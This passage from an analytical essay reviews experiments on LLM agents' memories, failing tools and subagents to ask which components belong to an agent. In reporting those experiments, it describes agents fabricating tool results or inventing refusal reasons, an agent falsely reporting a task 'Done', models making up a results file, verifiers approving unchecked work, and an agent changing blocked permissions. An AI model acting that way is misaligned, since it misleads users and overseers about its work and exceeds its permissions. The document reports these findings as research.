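A warning to verify the advice before acting reduced the harm with Qwen3.5-27B by 17.2 points, but it also reduced the benefit of helpful advice by 11.0 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the warning made the agent less compliant in general. But the warning seems to have been somewhat selective, since in their results it removed about four-fifths of the harm and only about a third of the benefit. The warned students were even more selective, since they still accepted all the genuine words.

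### Errors that look like memories

A second record helps only if the agent can tell which record is wrong. In the nightly rewrites of *Can an LLM dream?*, when an intact copy of the answer remained, accuracy was 79 percent if the damaged copies held random text but only 40 percent if they held plausible wrong details. When two plausible versions disagree, the agent may detect the conflict and still have no basis for choosing the true one. Choosing between two versions at random would have given about half of the 75 percent accuracy reached without corruption, which is close to the observed 40 percent.

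The study also found that most of the harm from false details came during the nightly rewrite. Accuracy fell by 21 points between the evening, when the agent still had the day's transcript, and the next morning, when it had only its memory. With a clean transcript, it fell by 8 points. Since the agent couldn't check its memory against anything by morning, its trust in a false entry is weak evidence of how it would treat an entry that it could check.

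Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, studied mistakes that come from using a memory where it doesn't apply. In one example, the remembered solutions to arithmetic problems paired the word "younger" with addition. The agent then used addition on a new problem that contained the word but called for subtraction. Nothing in the memory was false, and the new problem contained all the information needed to solve it correctly. Giving an agent more remembered examples of this kind made the mistake more common.

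In their main experiments, on a small Llama model, the model's confidence in an answer did little to reveal such errors. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, confidence scored between 0.499 and 0.681 at detecting them, while a measure based on the model's internal activity before it answered scored between 0.762 and 0.966. The researchers used the expected right and wrong answers to decide what to look for in that activity, so the result doesn't show that the model recognised its mistakes. The confidence scores do suggest a contrast with the students, whose average confidence was lower for the added word than for genuine ones. An agent's stated confidence may be a poor way to find out whether it doubts a memory.

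### Memories with links to their evidence

Zhu and colleagues suggest storing each fact with a pointer to its source, so that an agent can check the fact even after clearing its history. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a memory like this, called WikiTrace, in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*. It holds short lessons from earlier tasks, each linked to a summary and the full record of the run it came from. In one Minecraft crafting task, a lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent opened the record of a successful run, saw that the procedure had worked, and used it. An agent with the same lessons but no links followed the wrong lesson and failed.

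Across eight sets of tasks, agents averaged 79.5 points with no memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with both lessons and links. On tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, it failed 6.5 percent of the time with the lessons alone and 4.5 percent with both. It also failed 9.7 percent of the time when rerun without memory, so these failures are not all due to memory. A language-model judge traced 26 failures to wrong or misapplied lessons when the agent had the lessons alone, and 13 when it also had the links.

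Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to access to the past runs, but WikiTrace's prompt also included instructions on when to consult them. Even when the agent opened no past run, it scored higher than the agent without links and reported using fewer lessons. The instructions on when to consult past runs may have made it choose lessons more carefully.

Links can make an agent's use of its store more like a person's use of memory, even though they let the agent check an entry instead of accepting it automatically. In the text-based games, the agent opened a past run in only 22 percent of attempts at easy tasks and 44 percent at hard ones. Nearly two-thirds of these lookups began when nothing had gone wrong, and in most of those the agent read how a similar task had gone before, which is further use of the memory rather than distrust of it. In other cases, the agent looked more closely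 after an action failed or when it doubted a lesson, much as people try to recall where they learned something when a memory seems odd.

This argument supports integration only on the view based on access and trust. WikiTrace's files are read-only during a task, so the agent could drop a wrong lesson from its plan but could not correct it for next time. On the self-maintenance view, the store therefore lacks the upkeep that would make it part of the agent. It also gets less upkeep than the records in StateWise, which separate software corrected. If integration depends on smooth use, each check counts against it, because the agent's attention briefly turns from the task to the memory, as a loose hammer head draws a carpenter's attention to the hammer.

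Links would also make the bridge agent's acceptance of false memories easier to interpret. Suppose every date in the notes has a working link to its source, and the agent copies a false date that looks wrong but doesn't open the link. It had a reason to check and a way to do so, so its acceptance is better evidence of trust than it would be if the agent's history were no longer available. The agent may still have been saving tokens, but a check need not use many, and WikiTrace cost only 1.17 times as much per task as the lessons alone.

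## What agents do when a tool fails, and what it shows

Suppose the bridge agent's search tool starts returning errors halfway through the list. The agent might try the tool again, fetch the pages with a command-line program, or tell the user that it can't finish.

If the agent switches to the command-line program, that suggests it needed web pages, not that particular tool. If it keeps calling the broken tool, it may be attached to the tool, which would fit the views based on constant or smooth use. But it may also be repeating itself out of habit or have misjudged what went wrong. Only attachment would be evidence that the tool is part of the agent. Several experiments from 2026 help distinguish attachment from the other two explanations.

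### Retrying the same tool

In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 1,106 tasks with unreliable tools. A tool might time out, lose part of the agent's request, rename a field, change the format of its results or contradict another tool. Every task remained solvable, but the best model solved only 51.3 percent. After the first failed call, agents called the same tool again in 44 to 76 percent of runs, depending on the model, and stopped in fewer than 12 percent.

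Frequent retrying did not indicate how well a model performed. The most successful model retried often, and so did GPT-4o, which solved 35.9 percent of the tasks. Retrying was often right because, in most of these faults, the tool still worked if the agent called it correctly or read its output carefully.

The researchers then ran five models on 200 of the tasks, with and without the faults. The faults lowered success by roughly 35 to 50 points. After an agent failed a task, a brief explanation of what was wrong with the tools raised success by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Ten more rounds of work without an explanation added only 3.5 to 11.5 points. Tian and colleagues conclude that the main problem is diagnosing the faults. The result also counts against attachment to the tool as the main cause, because an explanation should help less if the agent already understands the fault and prefers the tool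 anyway.

### Whether the tool can still work

Whether a retry is sensible depends on the fault. Kaynar and colleagues included temporary faults that gave each retry an even chance of success. An agent that allowed itself three retries would get past such a fault with probability

1 − (1/2)³ = 0.875

The same agent would never succeed if the fault were permanent. It would look resourceful in one experiment and stubborn in the other, although its policy was the same in both.

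Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, address this by fixing in advance which responses can work, an approach they call scenario-controlled solvability. They divide episodes into three types:

| Type of episode | What the researchers block | What can work |
|---|---|---|
| Original tool still usable | Nothing permanently | Retrying |
| Switch needed | One of several tools that can do the job | Using another of them |
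| Nothing works | Every route to completing the task | Only stopping and asking for help |

In a shopping task, for instance, an agent that can't look up a product's details may be able to search for the product by name. If it keeps trying the original tool, it may be waiting out a temporary fault, overlooking a substitute or failing to accept that the task is impossible, depending on the type of episode. Stopping is premature when the fault is temporary or a substitute exists, but correct when the task is impossible.

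At first the agent can't tell which type of episode it is in, so a single retry is reasonable in all of them and we learn very little from it. We learn more from a fifth identical call to a tool that has clearly refused the first four.

Random faults make an agent's response even harder to interpret. In Bench2Robust, tools that the researchers had not blocked still returned faulty responses to up to 40 percent of calls, so an agent could switch to the right tool and still fail. Across seven models and ten sets of tasks, faults lowered the success rate in 69 of 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 points. Success rates don't show how often agents switched tools.

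Chen and colleagues also gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a guide to which tools could replace which, when to retry and how often recovery had worked before. With the original tools, its success rate under faults rose from 20.1 to 36.9 percent without retraining. They trained on episodes where nothing works but did not test on them, because the benchmarks they built on give no credit for stopping correctly.

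### Noticing that something is wrong

An agent can't choose between retrying and switching if it hasn't noticed a fault. In Kraishan's experiments, agents reported a problem in 91.3 percent of trials with an explicit error, such as a timeout or a missing tool, and in 58.8 percent of trials in which a tool returned a plausible wrong value. The second figure overstates how often they detected the fault, because they also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials in which the call had worked. Telling agents to check every result made no clear difference.

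*When Tools Fail* (2026), which introduces the ToolMaze benchmark, found a similar gap, with recovery rates 37.15 percent lower for faults without an error message than for explicit errors. Larger models handled faults better, but this ability improved 3.66 times more slowly with size than general performance on the tasks.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) altered the agent's request instead of the tool's output. For example, a request for the weather in London might be changed to one for Manchester before it reached the tool. Over 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, this raised the error rate from 52.4 to 74.5 percent. In 286 pairs a right answer became a wrong one, and in 157 of these the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. The agents in those 157 runs had accepted the answer to a question they hadn't asked, so persistence was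 not the problem.

Changing course is also weak evidence that an agent has diagnosed a fault. Kraishan compared models that reason at length before acting with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models treated faults as problems 9.3 points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups did not clearly differ in how often they recovered.

### Two clean runs can disagree

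Kraishan counted an agent as recovered if it left the simulated environment in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model on the same task. But two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time, so recovery rates after a fault should be compared with that figure rather than with 100 percent.

| Fault | Same end state as a fault-free run | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
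| None | 63.3% | |
| Plausible wrong value | 60.4% | −2.9 points |
| Timeout | 59.6% | −3.7 points |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% | −4.1 points |
| Missing tool | 39.9% | −23.4 points |

Although 40.4 percent of runs with a timeout failed, comparison with the baseline showed a clear effect only for the missing tool. The figure for wrong values may miss some errors, because an agent can report a wrong number to the user and still leave the environment in the correct state.

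On the dependence view, the 23.4-point fall would measure how far the missing tool belonged to the agent. Kraishan attributes the fall to the loss of a capability, which no retry can undo. But this fault, like Kraishan's others, occurred only once, so agents probably failed partly because they believed a message that the tool was unavailable and never tried it again. If so, the fall measures their trust in the message as well as their need for the tool.

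### Habit and the form of the error

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether agents repeat failed calls from something like habit. Harnesses usually add a failed call to the context window word for word, followed by the error message. Gumaan measured how likely a model was to write the same call before and after this happened. With p for that probability, the change splits into two parts:

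log p(after error) − log p(before) = copying effect + meaning effect

copying effect = log p(after neutral reply) − log p(before)

meaning effect = log p(after error) − log p(after neutral reply)

The neutral reply acknowledges the call without indicating whether it worked. The copying effect therefore comes from having the call's words in the context, and the meaning effect is the additional effect of reporting that the call failed.

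All six models became more likely to repeat a call after it failed, whereas simply learning from the error would have made them less likely to do so. When they had to choose among four possible actions, the probability of repeating the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54, and the copying effect accounted for 83 percent of the overall change. Replacing the failed call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76 percent of the change, but an instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats more common in full runs, because the model was back in the situation that had produced the call.

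These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind most working agents. The larger models Kraishan tested called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5 to 22.2 percent of trials with a fault, but did so with identical arguments in no more than 1.8 percent, so copying can't explain most of those repeats. Designers can also train an agent to repeat calls more or less often. Chen and colleagues gave no reward for an episode with four or more identical calls, and an agent trained that way might give up on a broken tool sooner even if the tool's role in its work stayed the same.

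Larger models are sensitive to the form of an error in other ways. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The table shows how often Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after an error that no retry could fix.

| How the error reached the model | Stopped |
|---|---|
| As the tool's ordinary result | 95% |
| Failed call deleted, note added to the user's earlier message | 2% |
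| Failed call kept, same note in a new message after it | 100% |

The notes in the last two rows had identical wording and told the model that retrying would not help. A new message also got the smaller Llama-3.1-8B to stop retrying, but stronger wording did not. Only Llama models showed such extreme differences, but the form of the error also affected other models when the error was temporary and retrying was the right response. Five of the six models in the first experiment retried in at most 37 percent of cases when the error came as the tool's ordinary result. When the researchers moved the error into a note, the same five almost always retried.

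It is much more plausible that persistence changed because the note's position affected how the model interpreted it than because moving a sentence changed whether the tool was part of the agent. A researcher who wants to use persistence as evidence that a tool is part of the agent should present the same fault in several forms and check that the agent responds the same way to each.

### Invented results

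Besides compensation, substitution, repair and collapse, agents can respond with fabrication, inventing the result that the tool failed to supply. For example, the bridge agent might get no search results for a footbridge and write 1931 in the table anyway.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested this with questions about fictional company records, such as the balance of a bank account. Only a tool could supply the answer, and it returned the same unusable response however often the agent called it. The agent had no way to get the answer, so the right response was to report the failure. The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value without warning that the value might be wrong, or refused for a made-up reason such as a privacy policy. The main results come from 688 questions put to Gemini-2.5-Flash, now an old model.

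| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error or timeout | Error | 0% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | OK | 45.3% |
| Garbled text in place of the value | OK | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date or unavailable value | OK | 18.6% |
| Record without the needed field | OK | 14.0% |
| No data | OK | 8.1% |
| Response cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |

The overall rate was 14.10 percent. It fell to 0.87 percent when one added sentence required the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded or failed. Sethi and colleagues also examined the standard prompts of nine widely used agent frameworks and found that none includes instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

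Their definition of fabrication includes repeating a garbled value as if it were the answer. An agent that does this has accepted a corrupted component, which is different from inventing a replacement for a missing one. The same problem affects the results of Kaynar and colleagues, who found fabrication in 17.3 percent of 2,100 runs with faulty tools. In one example, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent invented nothing but added up those rows correctly and reported $32,000 instead of $48,750.

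What the failed tool returned made a large difference to how agents performed. In a further test, Kaynar and colleagues kept the tool and the timing of the fault the same and changed only the tool's response. Agents gave wrong or unsupported answers in 35.2 percent of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8 percent with an empty result and 16.0 percent with a message that the data was unavailable. Cut-off responses did much less harm in Sethi and colleagues' experiment, probably because it was obvious there that a value was missing, whereas half a table can look complete.

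When a permanent fault produced a visible error in these experiments, agents that retried at most once fabricated in 20.7 percent of runs, compared with 7.0 percent for agents that retried three or more times. The more persistent agents mostly ended by reporting the failure. This doesn't show that retrying made them honest, since the faults that prompt retries are also the hardest to mistake for data.

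Sethi and colleagues' results fit an agent that has to answer and has no instructions for reporting a failure. Their model did not fabricate when it had a message that information was missing, and one sentence of instructions stopped it from fabricating in nearly every other case. Some people with memory loss fill the gaps with false memories without realising it, so one might argue that an agent that fabricates has lost part of its own memory. The comparison is limited, because a person with memory loss gets no message that a memory is missing.

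The harness can cause agents to fabricate results even when no tool has failed. Gurram found that agents reported tool results without running any tool in 0 to 42.5 percent of runs, depending on the model. In nearly all the fully logged runs without a tool call, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same response. The harness accepted the answer and ended the run without carrying out the request. When one model used a different interface for calling tools, the share of its runs with a tool call rose from 61 to 93.5 percent.

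An ablation or corruption test can mislead when an agent rarely runs its tools. Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 165 of 175 runs, and its error rate was about 95 percent whether or not the requests were altered. The small effect of altering requests could be mistaken for evidence that the model didn't depend on its tools.

### Repair by the harness

On the self-maintenance view, a tool is part of whichever agent keeps it working. Applying this view requires knowing which component repaired the tool, and in many systems the harness handles faults before the base model has to.

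*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes a harness that watches for signs of failure, identifies the likely cause, chooses a remedy and checks the result. For example, it waits and retries after a timeout, and searches again when information is out of date. On 100 simulated tasks with faults of varying frequency, it succeeded in 98.8 percent of runs, compared with 94.5 percent for a harness that only retried and 93.8 percent for one that started again with a new plan. Its advantage was larger when each harness had only one attempt at recovery, with a success rate of 94.0 percent, compared with 85.3 percent for retrying and 88.2 percent for replanning.

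That comparison used fixed programs in place of a model's decisions. When the researchers added a real model, all three harnesses succeeded in all of their 30 runs. The main result is therefore evidence that matching the remedy to the fault helps, but not that it makes a working agent more reliable.

"Self-healing" also overstates what the harness does, since most of its remedies are compensation or substitution. Retrying, switching tools and searching again get the task done without repairing the tool. Correcting a badly formed request is closer to repair, but the request is something the agent has just produced rather than a component it relies on.

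Suppose a harness did restore a broken search tool. If the agent is the base model and harness together, the agent repaired its own tool, but if the agent is only the base model, the harness repaired the tool for it. We can't use the self-maintenance view to choose between these descriptions, because we have to know where the agent ends before we can say whether the agent did the repair.

Experiments can show which part of the system made the difference. When permissions were blocked, as described earlier, the difference came largely from the base model. In a small test by Woo and colleagues, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. Its two models made up a results file in 33 and 50 percent of runs. After the researchers changed how the software running the models presented the error, all 12 runs ended with an honest report. The models' weights stayed the same,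 so the change in the software made the difference. Neither result shows whether that software is part of the agent.

### What each response can support

Each response is evidence about the agent's relation to its tool only under certain conditions:

| Response | What it can support | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying | The agent prefers this particular tool | The fault is permanent, and the agent knows this and knows of an equally good substitute |
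| Substitution | The agent needs the function, not this tool | The substitute is no better or cheaper than the original |
| Repair | The agent maintains the tool | Switching would have been just as easy, and the agent did the repair itself |
| Fabrication | The agent will answer without the tool's authority | It knew the tool had failed and invented the value |
| Stopping | The agent depends on the function | It looked for a substitute and found none |

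An agent's use of a substitute is weaker evidence that the original tool was not part of it than it first appears, since one kidney can take over from the other and both are parts of the person. A researcher can learn more by restoring the original tool. If the bridge agent goes back to its search tool as soon as it works again, even though the command-line program is just as good, it has some preference for that tool. If it stays with the substitute, the two are probably interchangeable to it. None of these researchers set out to measure whether agents return to a restored tool.

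The condition on repair also weakens the best example of repair, DeepSeek-V4's fixing of the blocked permissions. Kaynar and colleagues had given every task another solution, yet the agent seldom succeeded when it couldn't change the permissions. Changing them was evidently much easier for it than finding the other solution, so the repair may show only that the agent took the easiest way to finish its task.

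## What happens when a subagent is removed or replaced

A subagent runs its own loop and may keep its own notes, so it can respond to a fault in ways that a search tool or a notes file cannot. If its search tool returns an error, the subagent can find another way to do the task and deliver its summary without mentioning the error. It can also ask the calling agent for help or wrongly report success. Perturbing a subagent therefore tests both the subagent and the agent that called it.

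Faults inside a subagent often don't spread to the rest of the system. *OrchestraBench* (2026) injected faults into chains of agents. The chains recovered completely when a tool failed, because the agent did the calculation without it. *MASIF* (2026) classified what happened to local errors in agent teams. The agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3 percent of cases and worked around it in another 14.3 percent. An orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, intervened in 9.8 percent, and another team member repaired the error in only 1.4 percent.

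When a subagent doesn't recover, the calling agent may never learn what went wrong. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compared agents that searched the web themselves with agents that delegated the search and saw only the final response. On questions where a web page refused access, agents working alone answered about 73 percent correctly, compared with 52 to 54 percent for agents that delegated. Delegated searches also met more refusals, so the affected questions may have differed. An agent's report can also be misleading. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done" after uploading its work to the wrong place.

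### Three ways to change a subagent

A researcher can remove the bridge agent's subagent, falsify its summaries, or give it a different base model.

| Manipulation | What stays the same | What a change in the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subagent | The other agents | The team needs the role, its occupant or both |
| Make its report wrong | The subagent and its place in the team | The calling agent uses what the report says |
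| Replace its base model | Role, instructions and tools | The particular model matters |

Removing a subagent can appear to help or hurt a team, depending on the measure. In *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a planner reads the requirements, an executor does the work and a verifier approves it, and the operating system enforces these roles. On 155 tasks with one model, removing the planner lowered the average partial score by 2.4 points, while removing the verifier raised it by 5.5. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed TeamBench runs of six models on 28 tasks, counting only complete passes. Removing the planner lowered the pass rate by 11 to 14 points, and removing the verifier lowered it by 11 to 12. On the dependence view, the verifier would be a substantial part of the team by pass rate and worse than useless by partial score, although the models and tasks also differed.

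Language models are unreliable at predicting how removing a subagent will affect a team, although asking for a prediction takes less compute than running the smaller team. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared such predictions with real removals in *Agents that Matter*, using a planning test based on Minecraft. The predictions were wrong in 30 to 52 percent of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the smaller team failed.

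### Wrong and missing reports

An early study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The researchers made one agent faulty in each of six teams, either by rewriting its instructions or by inserting errors into its messages. Performance fell by 23.7 percent in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next; by 10.5 percent in flat teams, where agents exchange messages as equals; and by 5.5 percent in hierarchical teams. The researchers attributed the smaller drop in hierarchical teams to the top agent seeing several versions of the answer, which reduced the harm from one bad version.

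In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested 15 kinds of fault in three teams, running on GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3. Their robustness score is the share of tasks a team still solves with a fault, out of those it solves without one. In MetaGPT, which writes code in a fixed sequence of steps, an unworkable plan reduced the score to 56 percent with GPT-5 and 44 percent with DeepSeek-V3. Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables and has a judge that sends flawed answers back for revision, kept a score above 89 percent with either model.

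Jia and colleagues also told Table-Critic's judge to trust another agent unconditionally, then inserted errors into that agent's reasoning. The score was 70.6 percent with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.3 percent with the stronger GPT-5, which followed the bad instruction more faithfully. Under Clark and Chalmers' condition of automatic endorsement, GPT-5's acceptance would count in favour of integration. But a single instruction produced that acceptance, so it is weak evidence of how the judge would treat the other agent without the instruction.

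A later and much larger study intercepted messages between agents. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran more than 29,000 trials on 100 tasks involving websites, software and office work. In the faulty runs, their software dropped, delayed, altered or replayed a message. In the clean runs, messages went through the same software unchanged, which served as a sham control. The three team structures differed in how a worker's evidence reached the final decision:

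| Team | Route of the worker's evidence | Success with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Through a verifier | 3.3% |
| Hierarchical | To a supervisor that checks it and decides | 3.2% |
| Flat | Through a verifier, and also directly | 53.0% |

Hierarchical teams did best in the 2024 study and worst in Zhou and colleagues' study, but the two studies use "hierarchical" differently. Zhou and colleagues' supervisor has only one worker, so it has no second version to compare. Another copy of the information, rather than the chain of command, seems to protect a team. When the worker's finished evidence went missing, the flat team's success rate was about 66.5 points higher than the other two teams' rates. When the request to the worker went missing, the difference was at most half a point, because the worker had produced nothing to send by either route.

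The worker could sometimes replace a missing observation while it was still using its tools. Zhou and colleagues withheld an observation at that stage in 110 runs of website administration tasks. The worker obtained another in 82 runs, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs in which it didn't obtain another failed. When they withheld the worker's finished evidence, no agent used a tool again. The worker had already completed its part of the workflow by then, so this doesn't mean the other agents judged its evidence unnecessary.

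These success rates are hard to interpret as measures of dependence. Some tasks counted as failures because the supporting evidence was incomplete, even when the answer was right. Teams could also succeed despite an error. In a follow-up test, flat teams completed every task with faulty messages, but an agent had accepted incorrect evidence in 97.2 percent of the runs.

Since 2024, researchers have moved from short problems to longer tasks and begun tracing what each agent receives. Stronger models have not removed the problem, because a model cannot use evidence it does not receive. In Zhou and colleagues' study, switching to the flat structure rescued 19.3 to 27.0 percent of failed runs, while switching to another model rescued only 0.2 to 4.5 percent.

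### When checking is nobody's job

A calling agent may overlook a subagent's error because it trusts the subagent as it would its own memory, or because it regards checking as another agent's job. Social psychologists call the second case diffusion of responsibility. People in a group often fail to act on a problem that each would have dealt with alone.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in teams of one manager and eight coders. The teams wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 percent of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught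 by a single agent's. With the older Opus 4.1, the gap was 5 points.

Mythos Preview teams tested the whole program and discovered harm less often than a single agent did, and they were less likely to fix the harm they discovered. Across five models, a single agent's program caught 24.1 points more cases than a team's. Controlling for testing, discovery and attempted fixes reduced the difference to 3.9 points, which was not statistically significant. These behaviours account for about 84 percent of the gap, although the analysis can't establish that they caused it. The language model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels. In a second task, building a news recommender, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

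The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of a single agent. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help.

Srinivasan and colleagues' results suggest another reason a faulty subagent might go unnoticed, although they did not plant one themselves. If the bridge agent overlooks a false date because it considers the summary the subagent's responsibility, it is treating the subagent as separate from itself. A person wouldn't leave an error in their own memory on the grounds that correcting it was a colleague's job. The overlooked error would then count against integration, even though the agent behaves as it would if it trusted the summary.

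To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could plant false dates in both the summary and the notes file, and in half the runs tell the bridge agent that it is responsible for every date. If the instruction leads the agent to catch more errors in the summary but not in the notes, diffused responsibility is the better explanation. If the agent catches more errors in both, the instruction may just have made it more careful.

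Poor checking is a third possibility. TeamBench's verifiers had the explicit job of judging the work, yet they approved 49.4 percent of the failing submissions on which they gave a verdict, or 22.3 percent of all failing submissions. Some verifiers approved without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that the work was complete.

### The role and the model that fills it

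Suppose a researcher replaces the subagent's base model, and the bridge agent still sends the same requests, checks the summaries as before and produces the same table. Having something that summarises reports is then integrated into how the bridge agent works, but the agent doesn't depend on this particular subagent.

A replacement's ability to take over doesn't show that the original subagent was never a part, just as one kidney can take over from the other though both are parts of the body. But the swap does count against any claim that the subagent belongs because of a special relationship, such as trust built up over earlier jobs. If the bridge agent trusts a newcomer just as much, it trusts whichever subagent fills the role.

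Lu and colleagues compared removing an agent with replacing its GPT-5.4 model by GPT-OSS-120B, keeping the role, instructions and tools. They measured how evenly importance was spread across a team of n agents. If pᵢ is agent i's share of the total effect, ignoring whether each effect was good or bad, then

H = −(1/log n) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is 0 when one agent accounts for the whole effect and 1 when all have equal shares. On the Minecraft test, the averages were:

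| Team | H when removing agents | H when replacing models |
|---|---|---|
| Agents work separately | 0.724 | 0.711 |
| Agents share findings as equals | 0.713 | 0.469 |
| Orchestrator directs workers | 0.580 | 0.929 |
| Orchestrator, and workers also share findings | 0.599 | 0.817 |

In teams with an orchestrator, the orchestrator stood out as especially important when agents were removed, but importance was spread widely when they were replaced. This fits the idea that such teams need an orchestrator more than they need a particular model in that role. But H measures only shares of importance, so it would also be high if every replacement had a tiny effect that was mostly chance. Also, among agents that shared findings as equals, importance was more concentrated under replacement than under removal.

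Whether behaviour is "unchanged" also depends on what the researcher measures. Lu and colleagues replaced the models of three agents in a medical team and found that the team's diagnostic accuracy held steady while its score on an ethics test rose by 4 points. Kim and colleagues found no clear difference in pass rates between teams whose roles were enforced by the operating system and teams whose roles were only stated in their instructions. But verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times without enforcement and 72 times with it.

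Some subagents are harder to replace than others. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that models coordinated worse in mixed teams than with copies of themselves, and that it mattered which model had which role. In the systems that *LatBridge* (2026) studied, agents exchange internal states instead of text, so a new model needs a matching interface, which engineers may have to train. The bridge agent's subagent is easy to replace partly because it writes its summaries in ordinary English.

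### Replacing the base model

The base model also fills a role. If another model could run the bridge agent's loop with no change in behaviour, consistency would require treating the original as interchangeable too. Two studies tested how interchangeable base models are by replacing an agent's model while keeping its harness.

In Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, one model took over a software repair from another partway through. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. With R for the share of tasks solved, the researchers calculated

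quality recovery = 100 × (R after swap − R weaker) / (R stronger − R weaker)

A score of 0 means the agent did as well as the weaker model working alone, and 100 means it matched the stronger one. The new model always kept the files the previous model had edited, but did not always receive the record of how the previous model had worked.

| Change of model | Record received | Claude pair | GPT pair |
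|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker to stronger | Full record | 47 | 36 |
| Weaker to stronger | None | 64 | 84 |
| Stronger to weaker | Full record | 50 | 79 |
| Stronger to weaker | None | 28 | 53 |

The outcome depended on both the new model and the work it inherited. A replacement model did better with its predecessor's record if the predecessor was the stronger model, and worse if the predecessor was the weaker one.

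Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, found that habits can pass between models in this way. They changed the model between the sessions of a long job and measured features such as how often it mentioned the budget. If v is the average value of a feature, the shift when model Y takes over from model X is

π = (v after swap − v of Y alone) / (v of X alone − v of Y alone)

A value of 0 means the new model keeps its own habit, and 1 means it matches its predecessor's. In web shopping, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. After inheriting the smaller model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model. Replacing the history with summaries weakened such effects. After a swap, summaries raised the larger model's average score from 23.7 to 29.9 percent, but lowered the smaller model's from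 28.6 to 14.7 percent, perhaps because they removed useful facts along with the habits.

Swap tests on subagents are harder to interpret when the new model can see the old one's history. If the new model behaves like the old one, the role may have produced the behaviour, or the new model may have copied it from that history. Researchers should therefore run the swap both with and without the history.

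Ganz and colleagues found that the choice of base model changed how many tasks the agent solved, which is evidence against full interchangeability. Even if two models behaved identically, that would not show that the base model lies outside the agent, because the agent produces nothing without some model in that role. Anyone who accepts this argument can't exclude a subagent merely because another model would do its job equally well.

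## How to design a test that separates the views

Most of the experiments so far changed a component in one or two ways and measured one or two responses. A test that separates the views has to combine several changes, because a result that counts as evidence on one view is often neutral on another. The design below uses the bridge agent and its notes file, but a researcher could adapt it to a tool or a subagent.

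### Tasks that need the notes

The researcher first fixes the tasks, the scoring and the number of steps allowed, so that nobody can pick favourable tasks afterwards. Suppose the tasks are 200 lists of forty obscure bridges, and a run succeeds if it produces a correct table within the step limit.

The next step is to check that the tasks need the notes. If the base model already knows the dates, the notes will look unimportant even if the agent normally relies on them. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) describe the same problem in hearing research in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* Animals without a working auditory cortex were very bad at telling rising sounds from falling ones when both covered the same frequencies. They were only slightly impaired when the frequencies partly differed, because they could tell the sounds apart by the first or last pitch alone.

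The agent must also be able to do the tasks when nothing is wrong. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) introduced a fault only in tasks the same agent had solved without one, so that they didn't mistake inability for an effect of the fault. But an agent can pass such a check by luck, since two fault-free runs often end differently. The undisturbed condition therefore needs fresh runs, not the ones used for the check.

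### Forking the run

The researcher lets each run continue until the agent first clears its context window, then forks the run into several copies. The copies share the agent's earlier work, so that work can't explain differences between them. In *DriftGuard* (2026), which measures the effect of single memories, the copies also share the random seed and the state of the tools and environment.

Exact copying is difficult because a saved state can leave out something that affects the rest of the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, and used a fixed program in place of a model. The restored copies departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 of them when tools failed 20 percent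 of the time. The saved state had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference.

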